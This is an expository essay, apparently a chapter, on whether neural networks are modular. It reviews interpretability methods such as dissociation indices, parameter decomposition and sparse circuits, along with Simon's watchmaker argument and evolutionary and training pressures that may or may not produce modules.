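Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested how far one has to change a network's coordinates before two tasks come apart. They multiply the list of activations *h* by a matrix *Q* and divide the result into three blocks: one for task A, one for task B and a residual block for everything else. They allow three kinds of matrix:

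- **Permutation.** *Q* only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- **Rotation.** *Q* turns the activation space without changing lengths or angles, so the blocks consist of directions at right angles to one another.
- **Bounded linear map.** *Q* can also stretch and skew the space, so the directions need not be at right angles. The ratio between its largest and smallest stretch has to stay below a limit.

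Each kind includes the one before it, so the strictest test that a network passes indicates how its computations are laid out.

Skewing matters when the directions of two signals are not perpendicular. Suppose that two neurons represent motion along (1, 0) and colour along (0.6, 0.8). When both signals have strength 1, the activations are (1.6, 0.8). Setting the first neuron to zero removes the motion signal but also part of the colour signal, leaving (0, 0.8). A skewed map converts the activations into an amount of motion and an amount of colour. A researcher can then set the motion to zero and convert back to get the full colour pattern, (0.6, 0.8).

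Saha and colleagues score the result with a double-dissociation index. They remove each block in turn and measure the drop in accuracy on both tasks. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if that is negative:

DDI = max(min(Δ₁ intended, Δ₂ intended) − max(Δ₁ unintended, Δ₂ unintended), 0)

Suppose removing block A lowers the score on task A by 60 points and on task B by 10, while removing block B lowers the score on task B by 50 points and on task A by 5. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

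They used it to revisit a 2019 result by Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues on recurrent networks. Recurrent networks apply the same weights to their own state at every time step, which makes them more like Simon's building than transformers are. Yang's group had found clusters of specialised neurons in networks that use softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU. The group found no such clusters in networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and concluded that tanh networks lacked modular structure.

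Saha and colleagues trained softplus and tanh networks, with 256 neurons each, on 11 tasks. They focused on two tasks that need different computations: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. For each neuron, they computed (*V*ᴬ − *V*ᴮ)/(*V*ᴬ + *V*ᴮ), where *V* is the variance of its activity across trials of a task. They called a neuron specialised if the result was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that its variance was more than three times as large in one task as in the other. They found that 74 per cent of the softplus neurons were specialised, compared with 30 per cent of the tanh neurons.

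The index shows what happens when they remove the blocks:

| Network and tasks | Single neurons | After rotation | After a bounded linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Softplus, two unrelated tasks** | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| **Tanh, two unrelated tasks** | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| **Tanh, motion and colour** | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |

The softplus network is already modular in its neurons. In the tanh network, even searching for the best way to sort the neurons raised the index only to 0.08. The two tasks still depend on different directions, but these directions are spread over the same neurons. After the linear map, the smaller of the two intended drops was 47 points greater than the larger of the two unintended drops.

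The last row comes from a separate experiment with ten networks. Each received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, with a signal indicating which to report. This is a harder test of independence than running one task at a time, because both kinds of evidence are present. Rotation was not enough to separate the two tasks, but a linear map was, with blocks of only 15 directions each. The index of 0.28 is larger than it looks, because these networks were right about 87 per cent of the time and a guess is right half the time, so losing a task completely lowers accuracy by only about 37 points.

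### Whether the network uses the modules

A matrix for 256 neurons has 65,536 entries, so the search could find blocks that contain the right information by chance, or information that the network never uses. In the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained the matrix to produce blocks from which a simple readout can recover the right answers. They guarded against these false findings by then running the network itself on 500 new trials per task with one block removed at every time step.

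They also compared the motion and colour maps with random ones. For each learned map, they drew 100 maps that stretch the space by the same amounts but in random directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps in the same experiment. When they shuffled the correct answers before training, the index was 0.01. The method also failed, as it should, on two pairs of tasks in the networks with 11 tasks. One pair was the comparison task and a version of it with a delay. The other pair shared the comparison but added a cue about which stimuli to attend to. Across all the settings they tried, the highest index for either pair was 0.05.

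These controls are good evidence that the tanh networks contain separable directions and depend on them. The exact index for a linear map is less certain, because 0.47 is the best result over all the block sizes and stretching limits tried. The index also measures specialisation rather than interaction, since the two blocks were never removed together.

The evidence from vision and language models is weaker because it rests on retrieval. Saha and colleagues trained the maps on examples that match in one respect and differ in another, such as the same scene in two painting styles. They then found each new image's nearest neighbours in each block. In Swin-Base, a transformer that classifies images, neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely as those in the content block to share the image's style, and neighbours in the content block were 5 times as likely as those in the style block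 to share its content. Using only a rotation, these ratios were 7 and 2.6, and using only a reordering of coordinates, both were close to 1.

The same search also separated grammar from meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In Pythia 410M, the grammar block was more accurate than the meaning block at finding sentences with the same structure. The gap was 94 per cent of the grammar block's accuracy after a linear map, compared with 33 per cent after reordering. Random labels gave ratios near 1 in the vision model, so the search alone does not create this separation.

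But a network can contain information in separate directions without using it separately. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction predicted 77 per cent of the variance in motion strength, yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a per cent. Saha and colleagues describe the vision and language results in their abstract as dissociations under ablation, but they tested those results only by retrieval and name an ablation test as a natural next step.

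### Searching for weak interactions

Saha and colleagues have to name two functions in advance, and whatever serves neither ends up in the residual block. To divide a whole network, an investigator needs a way to find the parts without first naming their functions.

The Local Interaction Basis, which Lucius Bushnaq and others proposed in 2024, looks for modules by minimising interactions between neighbouring layers. A small change *d* in one layer's activations changes the next layer's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a matrix of gradients. The method drops directions that do not matter to later computation and chooses new coordinates, *U* for one layer and *V* for the next, that make *VJU*⁻¹ close to diagonal over many inputs. If *VJU*⁻¹ were exactly diagonal, each direction would affect only one direction in the next layer.

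In small networks for modular arithmetic and image classification, the method found sparser interactions than principal component analysis, a standard way of choosing coordinates, but it brought no substantial improvement in language models. One obstacle is that *J* changes with the input wherever a network is nonlinear, so coordinates that make it diagonal for one input may not do so for another. Another is that the method finds at most as many directions as there are neurons, so it cannot separate features in superposition.

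Sparse-feature circuits, which Samuel Marks and colleagues also introduced in 2024, allow more directions than neurons. They start from sparse dictionary learning. For activations *x*, directions *d*ᵢ and strengths *f*ᵢ, it minimises

‖*x* − Σ*f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λΣ|*f*ᵢ|

The first term of the objective penalises error and the second penalises active features. Gradients are then used to estimate how much each feature affects a particular answer, and the circuit consists of the features and connections with the largest estimated effects. In small language models, such circuits accounted for grammatical agreement with far fewer units than equally good circuits of neurons would need. The explanations are shorter, but the objective doesn't penalise interactions between features, so two features that are each active on few inputs could still affect each other strongly whenever both are active.

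### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights instead of its activations. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) splits the weights into components that add up to the original, θ = Σ*P*ᵢ. It looks for components that are simple and tries to use as few as possible for each input, with gradients to estimate which ones matter for that input. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, but each component was as large as the whole network, so it needed too much memory for bigger models.

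Stochastic parameter decomposition, from the same year, uses smaller pieces. It also trains a second network to predict which pieces an input needs, and checks the predictions by randomly weakening the others. Researchers used it on a single layer of GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then extended the approach to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters.

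One method approximates each weight matrix *W* as a sum of subcomponents, *W* ≈ Σ*U*ᵢ*V*ᵢᵀ. Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the activations with *V*ᵢ and outputs *U*ᵢ scaled by the result. For example, if *V*ᵢ is (1, −2) and the activations are (2, 1), the dot product is 2 − 2 = 0, so the subcomponent contributes nothing on this input. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can represent mechanisms in superposition.

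For each subcomponent and each position in the text, the second network predicts an importance *g* between 0 and 1. The procedure multiplies the subcomponent by a number between *g* and 1 and checks whether the model's predictions stay the same. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength, and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. The training minimises

β₁*D*(adversarial) + β₂*D*(random) + β₃Σ|*g*|ᵖ + β₄*F* + β₅‖Δ‖²

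*D* is the difference between the predictions of the original model and those of the weakened model. The procedure draws the strengths at random in one case and searches for the permitted strengths that do the most damage in the other. The third term keeps the importances low. Δ is the part of the weights that the subcomponents leave out.

*F* penalises subcomponents that are needed for many inputs, because otherwise one subcomponent could combine several unrelated computations. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed network that fits 64 circuits into layers of 21 neurons, with only one circuit active at a time. A single subcomponent could represent eight circuits that share neurons, and the other terms would not favour splitting it.

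The test allows every combination of strengths. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both have to count as important. The test also detects backups. Parts A and B in the opening example could each do the same job, but they can't both count as unimportant, because one permitted combination switches off both. If the training succeeded perfectly, everything outside the important subcomponents would have almost no combined influence on the output. This is close to near-decomposability, except that it applies to each input separately.

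### How much the active parts explain

The procedure settled on 9,972 subcomponents, apart from some that were almost never important. On average, 205 of them mattered at any one position in the text, or about 2 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text with different sets of subcomponents switched on. They also converted each result into the share of the original training after which the model had predicted equally well:

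| Subcomponents in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 2.71 | 100% |
| **All at full strength** | 2.72 | 82% |
| **Less important ones weakened at random** | 2.84 | 27% |
| **Only those with importance above 0** | 2.94 | 12% |
| **Only those with importance above 0.5** | 3.02 | 8% |

The increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because it returns the model to the performance it had early in training. The 205 subcomponents therefore reproduce much of what the model does but miss a good deal of what it learned later. This compares well with the earlier approximation of GPT-4, in which replacing a single layer reduced performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The comparison is rough, however, because the two models are very different.

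In the harsher adversarial test, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the divergence between the two models' predictions, which is 0 if they are identical and about 67 if all the decomposed weights are zero. The divergence was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging strengths, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. The supposedly unimportant subcomponents can severely disrupt the model's predictions when a search chooses the worst combination. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable, and ordinary text may never produce such a combination. Still, their results are much better evidence that the remaining influences are weak on average than that they are always weak.

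The same problem appears in their study of single predictions. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 59 per cent after "lost". A circuit of six subcomponents raises this to 90 per cent. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and the others detect a verb that a pronoun might follow. The explanation is easy to understand, but the probability falls below 0.05 per cent when a search finds the most damaging way to weaken the other subcomponents.

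A circuit chosen to withstand such a search needs 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability falls to 44 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all 150. They suspect that much circuit research has the same weakness as the circuit of six, because researchers usually replace everything outside a circuit in one fixed way.

### The interactions that remain

With 205 subcomponents active at one position, 20,910 pairs could interact, compared with almost 50 million pairs among all 9,972 subcomponents. Knowing which subcomponents are active therefore reduces the number of possible interactions by a factor of more than 2,000, but it does not show how strong the remaining ones are.

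In attention layers, one can write some of the interactions down exactly. An attention head decides how much to draw from an earlier word by comparing a query from the current word with a key from the earlier one. Apart from an adjustment for the distance between the words, the score is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

score = Σ (*x* · *V*ᵢ)(*U*ᵢ · *U*ⱼ)(*V*ⱼ · *y*)

Here *x* and *y* are the activations at the two words, *i* is a query subcomponent, and *j* is a key subcomponent. Each term is a product, so a query subcomponent has no effect through a pair whose key subcomponent reads zero.

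In the model's second attention layer, for example, one query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is". It is usually important only if a word such as "it" or "there" came earlier, because it acts mainly through two key subcomponents that respond to those words. The layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs. However, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are important at more than 96 per cent of positions, and most of the layer's attention scores seem to involve at least one of them. These two subcomponents connect parts that might otherwise be nearly independent.

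For one pair of subcomponents in the feedforward blocks, Bushnaq and colleagues report the effects of removing each one separately and both together, which are needed to test for interaction. When the model has to close an angled bracket, it gives the right symbol a probability of 54.7 per cent. Removing one subcomponent lowers this to 15.8 per cent, removing the other lowers it to 24.3, and removing both lowers it to 4.6. The joint drop is 19 percentage points smaller than the sum of the separate drops. But if each removal multiplied the probability by a fixed factor, removing both would leave 7.0 per cent, so on that scale the joint effect is somewhat larger than expected. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on the scale. Because both subcomponents belong to the same circuit, the result provides little evidence about interactions between modules.

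For the feedforward blocks in general, Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that subcomponents interact more simply than they might have. They call this evidence encouraging but far from definitive. Their diagrams of connections use gradients, which can miss the effects of large changes.

They also tried to change one subcomponent without disturbing the rest. They picked one that is active at the start of emoticons and redirected its output so that the model would predict a surprised face. The edit worked with limited side effects, although ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better. They chose this task because the model had a few subcomponents that did little else, so it is an unusually favourable case of causal modularity.

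### Few active parts and weakly linked groups

A network can use few parts on each input and have no modules at all. Consider a network with 100 parts, of which every input uses five:

- **Random sets.** If each input uses a random set of five, only ten pairs are active at once. But any given pair occurs together on about one input in 495, so over many inputs an investigator may have to understand all 4,950 pairs.
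- **Fixed groups.** If the parts form 20 groups of five and each input uses one group, only 200 pairs ever occur together. The investigator can study one group and ignore the others.

Both networks have the same number of active parts, but only the second is nearly decomposable. In fact, it is completely decomposable over these inputs. The first resembles the building with random links, where each cubicle had few partners but no rooms formed.

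The language model's average of 205 active subcomponents is consistent with either arrangement. Bushnaq and colleagues found that 95 of the 150 subcomponents in the princess circuit also appeared, at the same positions, in a circuit for "The prince lost his crown". Overlap is expected between two nearly identical sentences, and it could come from a shared module or from parts that combine differently in every context. To find out which, researchers would have to group the subcomponents using one set of texts, then measure interactions within and between the groups on another set. They would also need to decide how to treat the few subcomponents that are active almost everywhere.

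### More than one explanation that fits

Even a division that passes tests on new inputs may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler logical steps can produce XOR in several ways. The network might check whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, then combine the results. Or it might check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then combine those results.

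Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. When they interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry out their steps. A match had to produce the right output, and changing a step in the algorithm also had to have the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. They still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

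The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which has to do many things, has fewer rival interpretations. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

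Some of these rivals would probably fail the stricter test that Bushnaq and colleagues use. A circuit that works when everything else is off may stop working when some of the other neurons are on, as the six subcomponents did. But nobody has shown that the stricter test leaves only one explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when they halved, doubled or quadrupled the number available. In the dictionary methods they compared it with, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This stability is encouraging, but two runs could find the same number of subcomponents and still divide the weights differently.

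Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter if each lets people predict and control what the network does. Near-decomposability doesn't require a unique division either, since a network could have weakly linked parts in more than one set of coordinates. But the divisions must lead to the same predictions about the network's behaviour. If one division implies that accuracy will drop by 10 points when two groups are removed together, and another implies a drop of 40, researchers can remove both groups and reject at least one of the divisions.

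## Whether training should be expected to produce modules

These tests all examine finished networks, but how a network formed is also evidence of whether it has modules. Simon thought that hierarchies are common in nature because complex systems form much faster from stable parts. If training works similarly, there is some reason to expect modules even in untested networks.

### The two watchmakers

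Simon told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Both men often have to put down their work to answer the phone. When Tempus does so, his unfinished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable subassembly, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

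Suppose a watchmaker has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, while Tempus has to complete only one. But Tempus loses about 100 parts' work per interruption, against about 5 for Hora. Tempus also finishes only 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora finishes nine in ten of his assemblies. Simon multiplied the three ratios, 1/111 × 20 × 20,000, and estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

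The exact ratio is about half that. Let *E*ₖ be the expected number of times a watchmaker has to add a part, including attempts that fail, to complete an assembly of *k* parts. He needs *E*ₖ₋₁ additions to reach *k* − 1 parts and then one more, which succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If it fails, he starts over, so *E*ₖ = (*E*ₖ₋₁ + 1)/(1 − *p*). For an assembly of *n* parts, this gives

*E*ₙ = ((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1)/*p*

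With *p* = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions per watch. Hora needs 10.6 for each assembly, or about 1,170 for all 111, so Tempus needs close to 2,000 times as many. Simon's ratio was twice as large because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts.

He did not take the number seriously, and a factor of two does not weaken his argument. The interruption rate matters far more. If *p* is 0.001, Tempus takes only 1.5 times as long as Hora. With no interruptions, Tempus is faster, because Hora spends 110 extra steps joining subassemblies, so Hora's advantage comes entirely from the work that Tempus loses to interruptions.

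The argument therefore assumes that systems form step by step, that an interruption destroys unfinished work, and that some intermediate forms are stable. Simon's version for biology needs no watchmaker, since parts drift together at random and disperse again unless they reach a stable combination. He concluded that among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve".

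Even where these assumptions hold, they do not imply near-decomposability. A subassembly that holds together on its own needs firm internal connections, but its connections to the rest of the finished watch may be just as firm. The wheels of a working watch drive one another, much like the parts of the Watt governor.

### Gradient descent loses little work

Networks usually learn by *gradient descent*, which uses the gradient of the error to adjust all the weights slightly at each step. Every part is present from the start. If the computer fails, engineers resume training from a saved copy of the weights. In the parable's terms, *p* is close to zero, so Hora's method has little advantage.

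Another of Simon's examples is closer to gradient descent. A burglar who tries settings blindly on a safe with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 99, needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct number, whatever the other dials show, the burglar needs only about 500 on average. The gradient gives a similar clue about every weight at once, but the clue about one weight depends on the current values of the others.

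Suppose a network's output is the product of several weights, each of which starts at 0.1 and has to reach 1. With two weights, the output changes at a rate of 0.1 as either of them grows. With five, the rate is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, so learning starts very slowly. A computation that needs many parts at once is therefore slow to learn, unless some of its parts are already useful for something else. Such parts resemble stable intermediate forms, and they give some reason to expect networks to build complicated abilities from simpler ones. But nothing in this process keeps the simpler parts separate afterwards, because further training can add any connection between them that reduces the error.

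### Experiments with simulated evolution

The same thing happens in simulated evolution, where a program makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the most successful. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, note that such simulations usually produce non-modular networks when the goal stays the same. Even a network that starts modular soon acquires connections that improve its performance and make its modules less distinct.

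Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found in 2005 that modules do appear if the goal keeps changing and each new goal combines the same subgoals differently. For example, a network with an eight-pixel retina might have to report whether there are objects on both the left and the right, and later whether there is one on at least one side. Their networks evolved a module for each subgoal, so when the goal changed, only the connections between modules had to change. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) models this process mathematically and suggests why changing goals can speed up evolution.

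Changing goals do not always make networks more modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks whose targets alternated as hosts and parasites adapted to each other. These networks did not become more modular for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the relevant genes were involved in the coevolution. In real bacteria, Parter and colleagues linked more variable habitats to more modular metabolism, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* later questioned that link.

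Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal constant and put a cost on connections instead. Their networks had the same eight-pixel retina and had to report whether there was an object on both sides. In 50 runs, they selected networks for performance alone. In 50 others, they also favoured networks with a low total for the squared lengths of their connections. Each run lasted 25,000 generations. The modularity score in the table is the share of connections inside groups minus the share expected by chance, and all figures except the percentage of runs are medians:

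| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Modularity score** | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| **Runs that put left and right inputs in separate modules** | 0% | 56% |
| **Accuracy** | 98% | 100% |
| **Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side"** | 65 | 3 |
| **Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides"** | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues then searched for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range, including many with high costs and no clear modules. This explains why selection for performance alone did not produce modules. It also means that low error doesn't show that a trained network is modular. The lowest-cost networks with perfect performance were modular, so selection that included cost favoured modularity.

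The cost also raised modularity, though less, on a task that needed information from the whole retina and did not divide into left and right. A network's connections can therefore form modules that do not correspond to separate parts of its task. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that networks evolved without the cost did not become hierarchical, even on a hierarchical task, while networks evolved with it became both modular and hierarchical.

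### Modules without selection

Modules can also form without any goal. *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, 2025) models grid cells, which are brain cells that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. The cells form a few groups, each with its own spacing, even though their other properties change gradually across the brain region.

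Their explanation is a process they call peak selection, which combines a gradual change across the region with competition between nearby cells. Suppose, for illustration, that this competition allows only two spacings, 40 and 56 centimetres. The advantage of the 40-centimetre spacing falls smoothly from 10 at one end of the region to 6 at the other, while that of the 56-centimetre spacing rises smoothly from 6 to 10. The winning spacing then jumps from 40 to 56 centimetres halfway across, although nothing else changes abruptly there. According to MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, the number of modules in the model stays the same when the system gets larger.

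This shows that sharp modules can form without a detailed plan or a modular task. But the gradient here is a gradual change across space, unrelated to gradient descent, and the neurons in a transformer's layer have no spatial neighbours. Reordering them, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Peak selection therefore gives little reason to expect modules in a standard language model.

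### The pressures in ordinary training

Language models are trained toward one goal, predicting the next piece of text, and training usually mixes many kinds of text at every stage, so they do not face changing goals as Kashtan and Alon's networks did. The closer comparison is *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010). In its simulations, a single gene network had to produce different patterns of activity under different conditions, and it had to gain new patterns without losing old ones. Modules arose because they kept the patterns from interfering with one another. A language model likewise has to handle arithmetic, gossip and legal prose with one set of weights.

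Varied data can also remove unnecessary connections directly. Suppose an output should equal the first of two inputs, and the network computes *ax*₁ + *bx*₂. If the two inputs are always equal during training, any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 fit the data perfectly, including 0.5 and 0.5. If some examples instead have *x*₂ = −*x*₁, the weights must also satisfy *a* − *b* = 1. The only solution is then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which removes the connection from the second input.

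*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) derives exact conditions under which each neuron encodes a single variable, for energy-efficient networks whose neurons cannot have negative activity. These conditions depend on the range of combinations in which the variables occur, rather than on their statistical independence. Experiments on several kinds of trained network confirmed predictions from the theory. Ordinary language models, however, are not trained to limit the activity of their neurons.

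Nor are they normally penalised for connections in the way that Clune's networks were. Many training runs use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, but this can favour many weak connections over one strong one. If ten neurons carry the same signal, a single weight of 1 from one of them adds 1 to the penalty, while weights of 0.1 from all ten have the same effect and add only 0.1. Having many weak connections makes it risky to ignore what lies outside a group.

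A connection cost also may not work as well under gradient descent as in simulated evolution. Clune and colleagues mention a 1992 experiment in which a preference for short connections made learning networks more modular, but a later study could not reproduce this with other learning algorithms. The networks that Filan and colleagues trained with L1 regularisation, which also penalises weights, were far less clustered than their shuffled copies. Researchers can add other pressures, such as the one in Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, but modules that appear only under such pressures are not evidence about ordinary training.

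### The case for modules in language models

Han and colleagues argue that language models develop modules for a different reason than the brain does. In the brain, using separate neurons for separate tasks saves energy by keeping most neurons quiet. Language models don't get this benefit, but the models in the study still developed specialised neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that the cause is interference, which can happen both while a model processes text and while it learns.

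During processing, different kinds of information may get mixed up if the same neurons represent them at the same time. During learning, a change that improves one ability may damage another. Suppose arithmetic and grammar both depend on one weight, and raising it helps arithmetic while lowering it helps grammar. Training on one then undoes some of what the network learned about the other. If they use separate weights, the arithmetic examples have no gradient on the grammar weights. This lost learning is the closest thing in training to the work Tempus loses, and separate groups of neurons would protect against it much as Hora's subassemblies do.

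The threat is smaller when training mixes examples from different tasks, because the network can reach a compromise between them instead of forgetting one while it learns another. Interference also depends on how often two abilities are used together. Features that seldom coincide can share neurons with little interference, as the five features arranged in a pentagon in two neurons did. So the abilities that most need their own neurons are those a model constantly combines with others. Grammar is an obvious candidate, and Han and colleagues found that ablating language neurons barely affected tasks in other domains. But many of those neurons were in early layers, where the models had few neurons specialised for reasoning, so interference is not the only possible explanation for the separation.

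Reuse across tasks is another reason to expect modules. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (2023) describes earlier work in which recurrent networks that learned many tasks developed modules for patterns of activity that several tasks shared. Damage to one module affected only the tasks that used it. Such modules could make a network easier to explain, because one explanation of a module would apply to several tasks.

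Some researchers expect modules on more general grounds. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, a forum post, holds that trained models must consist of specialised modules, as all software does. It argues that cooperating modules need a consistent format for their messages, so anyone who worked out the format could read everything that passed between them. This would be very useful if true, but the argument derives the formats by assuming the modules exist, and gives little reason why training should produce them.

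These arguments also don't show that modules would interact weakly. Interference is a reason to keep two computations from corrupting each other, but they can avoid that and still exchange a lot of information. For example, a model reading a physics problem has to pass the information it gets from the grammar to the computation that works out the physics.

### The case against

The main reason to expect tangled networks is that sharing saves neurons. Suppose ten tasks each compare two quantities, and a comparison takes 100 neurons. Ten separate copies would use 1,000 neurons, while one shared copy would use 100. The shared comparison could still be a module, but every task would depend on it, like the rooms that exchanged heat through a corridor. A network can save even more neurons through superposition.

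This pressure is weak when neurons are plentiful. For example, the networks that Csordás and colleagues trained learned addition twice. Language models have far more neurons but also far more to learn, so it is hard to know whether they are short of capacity.

The comparison with software gives less reason to expect modules in trained networks than it seems to. In a comment on *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, someone who had spent five years reading the code of InnoDB, a component of the MySQL database, doubted that working software must have clear modules. Their example was a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs in almost every query that reads data. Programmers had optimised it for 20 years, and the commenter thought this pressure to optimise favours the easiest local fix, usually reusing an existing variable.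 Gradient descent might do the same, since it strengthens any available connection that reduces the error.

Another commenter replied that the function is a small part of the whole program, that its comments divide it into five phases, and that its conditions typically involve only four to eight variables. The first two points are evidence of modules at scales larger and smaller than the function. The third shows only sparsity, and sparse connections don't form modules if they are random. The exchange settles little because it rests on a quick look at one function, but it does show that a program can work reliably for decades without clear boundaries in a part that nearly every user depends on.

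Whether training produces modules may also depend on the input. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, report that specialised groups of neurons support complex behaviour, such as responses that depend on context, only when a network's input is low-dimensional (varies in few independent ways). Text varies in many ways, so if the result carries over to transformers, it is evidence against modules made of neurons. It is weaker evidence against modules made of directions, which they treat as a separate case.

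### Predictions about size and data

The accounts have different implications for what should happen if researchers enlarge a network or vary its training data:

| Account | Larger network, same data | More varied data, same size |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable intermediate forms** | No clear change | More reuse of simple abilities, if the data include examples that teach them separately |
| **Changing goals** | No clear change | More modules if the data alternate between combinations of the same subtasks; less effect if they are mixed |
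| **Connection cost** | More modules only if training penalises connections | Modules that match the subtasks only if the data divide into subtasks |
| **Peak selection** | The same number of modules, if neurons have positions and compete locally | No clear change |
| **Avoiding interference** | More separation, because there is more room | More separation, especially between abilities that the model needs together |
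| **Saving capacity** | Less sharing and more duplicate computation | More sharing and overlap |

The last two accounts both predict more separation in larger networks, so size alone cannot distinguish them. The comparison between GPT-2 and much larger models does not help either, because it could not separate the effects of size and ability.

The two accounts imply opposite effects of more varied training data. To test them, researchers could train several networks of the same size on increasingly varied mixtures of text, each with enough examples of a few chosen tasks for every network to learn them. As the text becomes more varied, the neurons used for those tasks should separate if avoiding interference matters more, or increasingly overlap if saving capacity does. Researchers could then remove each task's group of neurons, separately and together, to see whether any separation also made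 the groups more independent.

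## What happens when networks are trained to be modular

Researchers can also force a network's parts to be weakly coupled during training, then check whether the network is easier to understand. These experiments test Simon's argument more directly than studies of ordinary networks, because the researcher controls the structure. If he was right, a network with weakly coupled parts should be easier to explain than an ordinary network that does the same job equally well. But few people will use an understandable network if it does its job badly or costs far more to train.

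A researcher can limit how many connections a network has, which makes it sparse, or limit where they go, which can give it block structure. The examples of heated buildings showed that a system can have either property without the other.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because training still computes its gradient and may make it large enough to keep. They also let only about a quarter of activations be nonzero.

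To look for circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. Each part of a circuit, which they call a node, is a single neuron, one channel in an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. For each task, an algorithm learned which nodes to keep by penalising both task errors and the number of nodes kept. It froze every discarded node at its average activity over the training text.

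One of the tasks is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in three steps:

1. In the first feedforward block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
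3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value makes the model choose a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with similar prediction loss.

Gao and colleagues tested the circuits by ablation in both directions. The circuits still performed their tasks when everything else was frozen at its average. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, which shows that no other parts could take over completely, the way A and B could for each other in the opening example.

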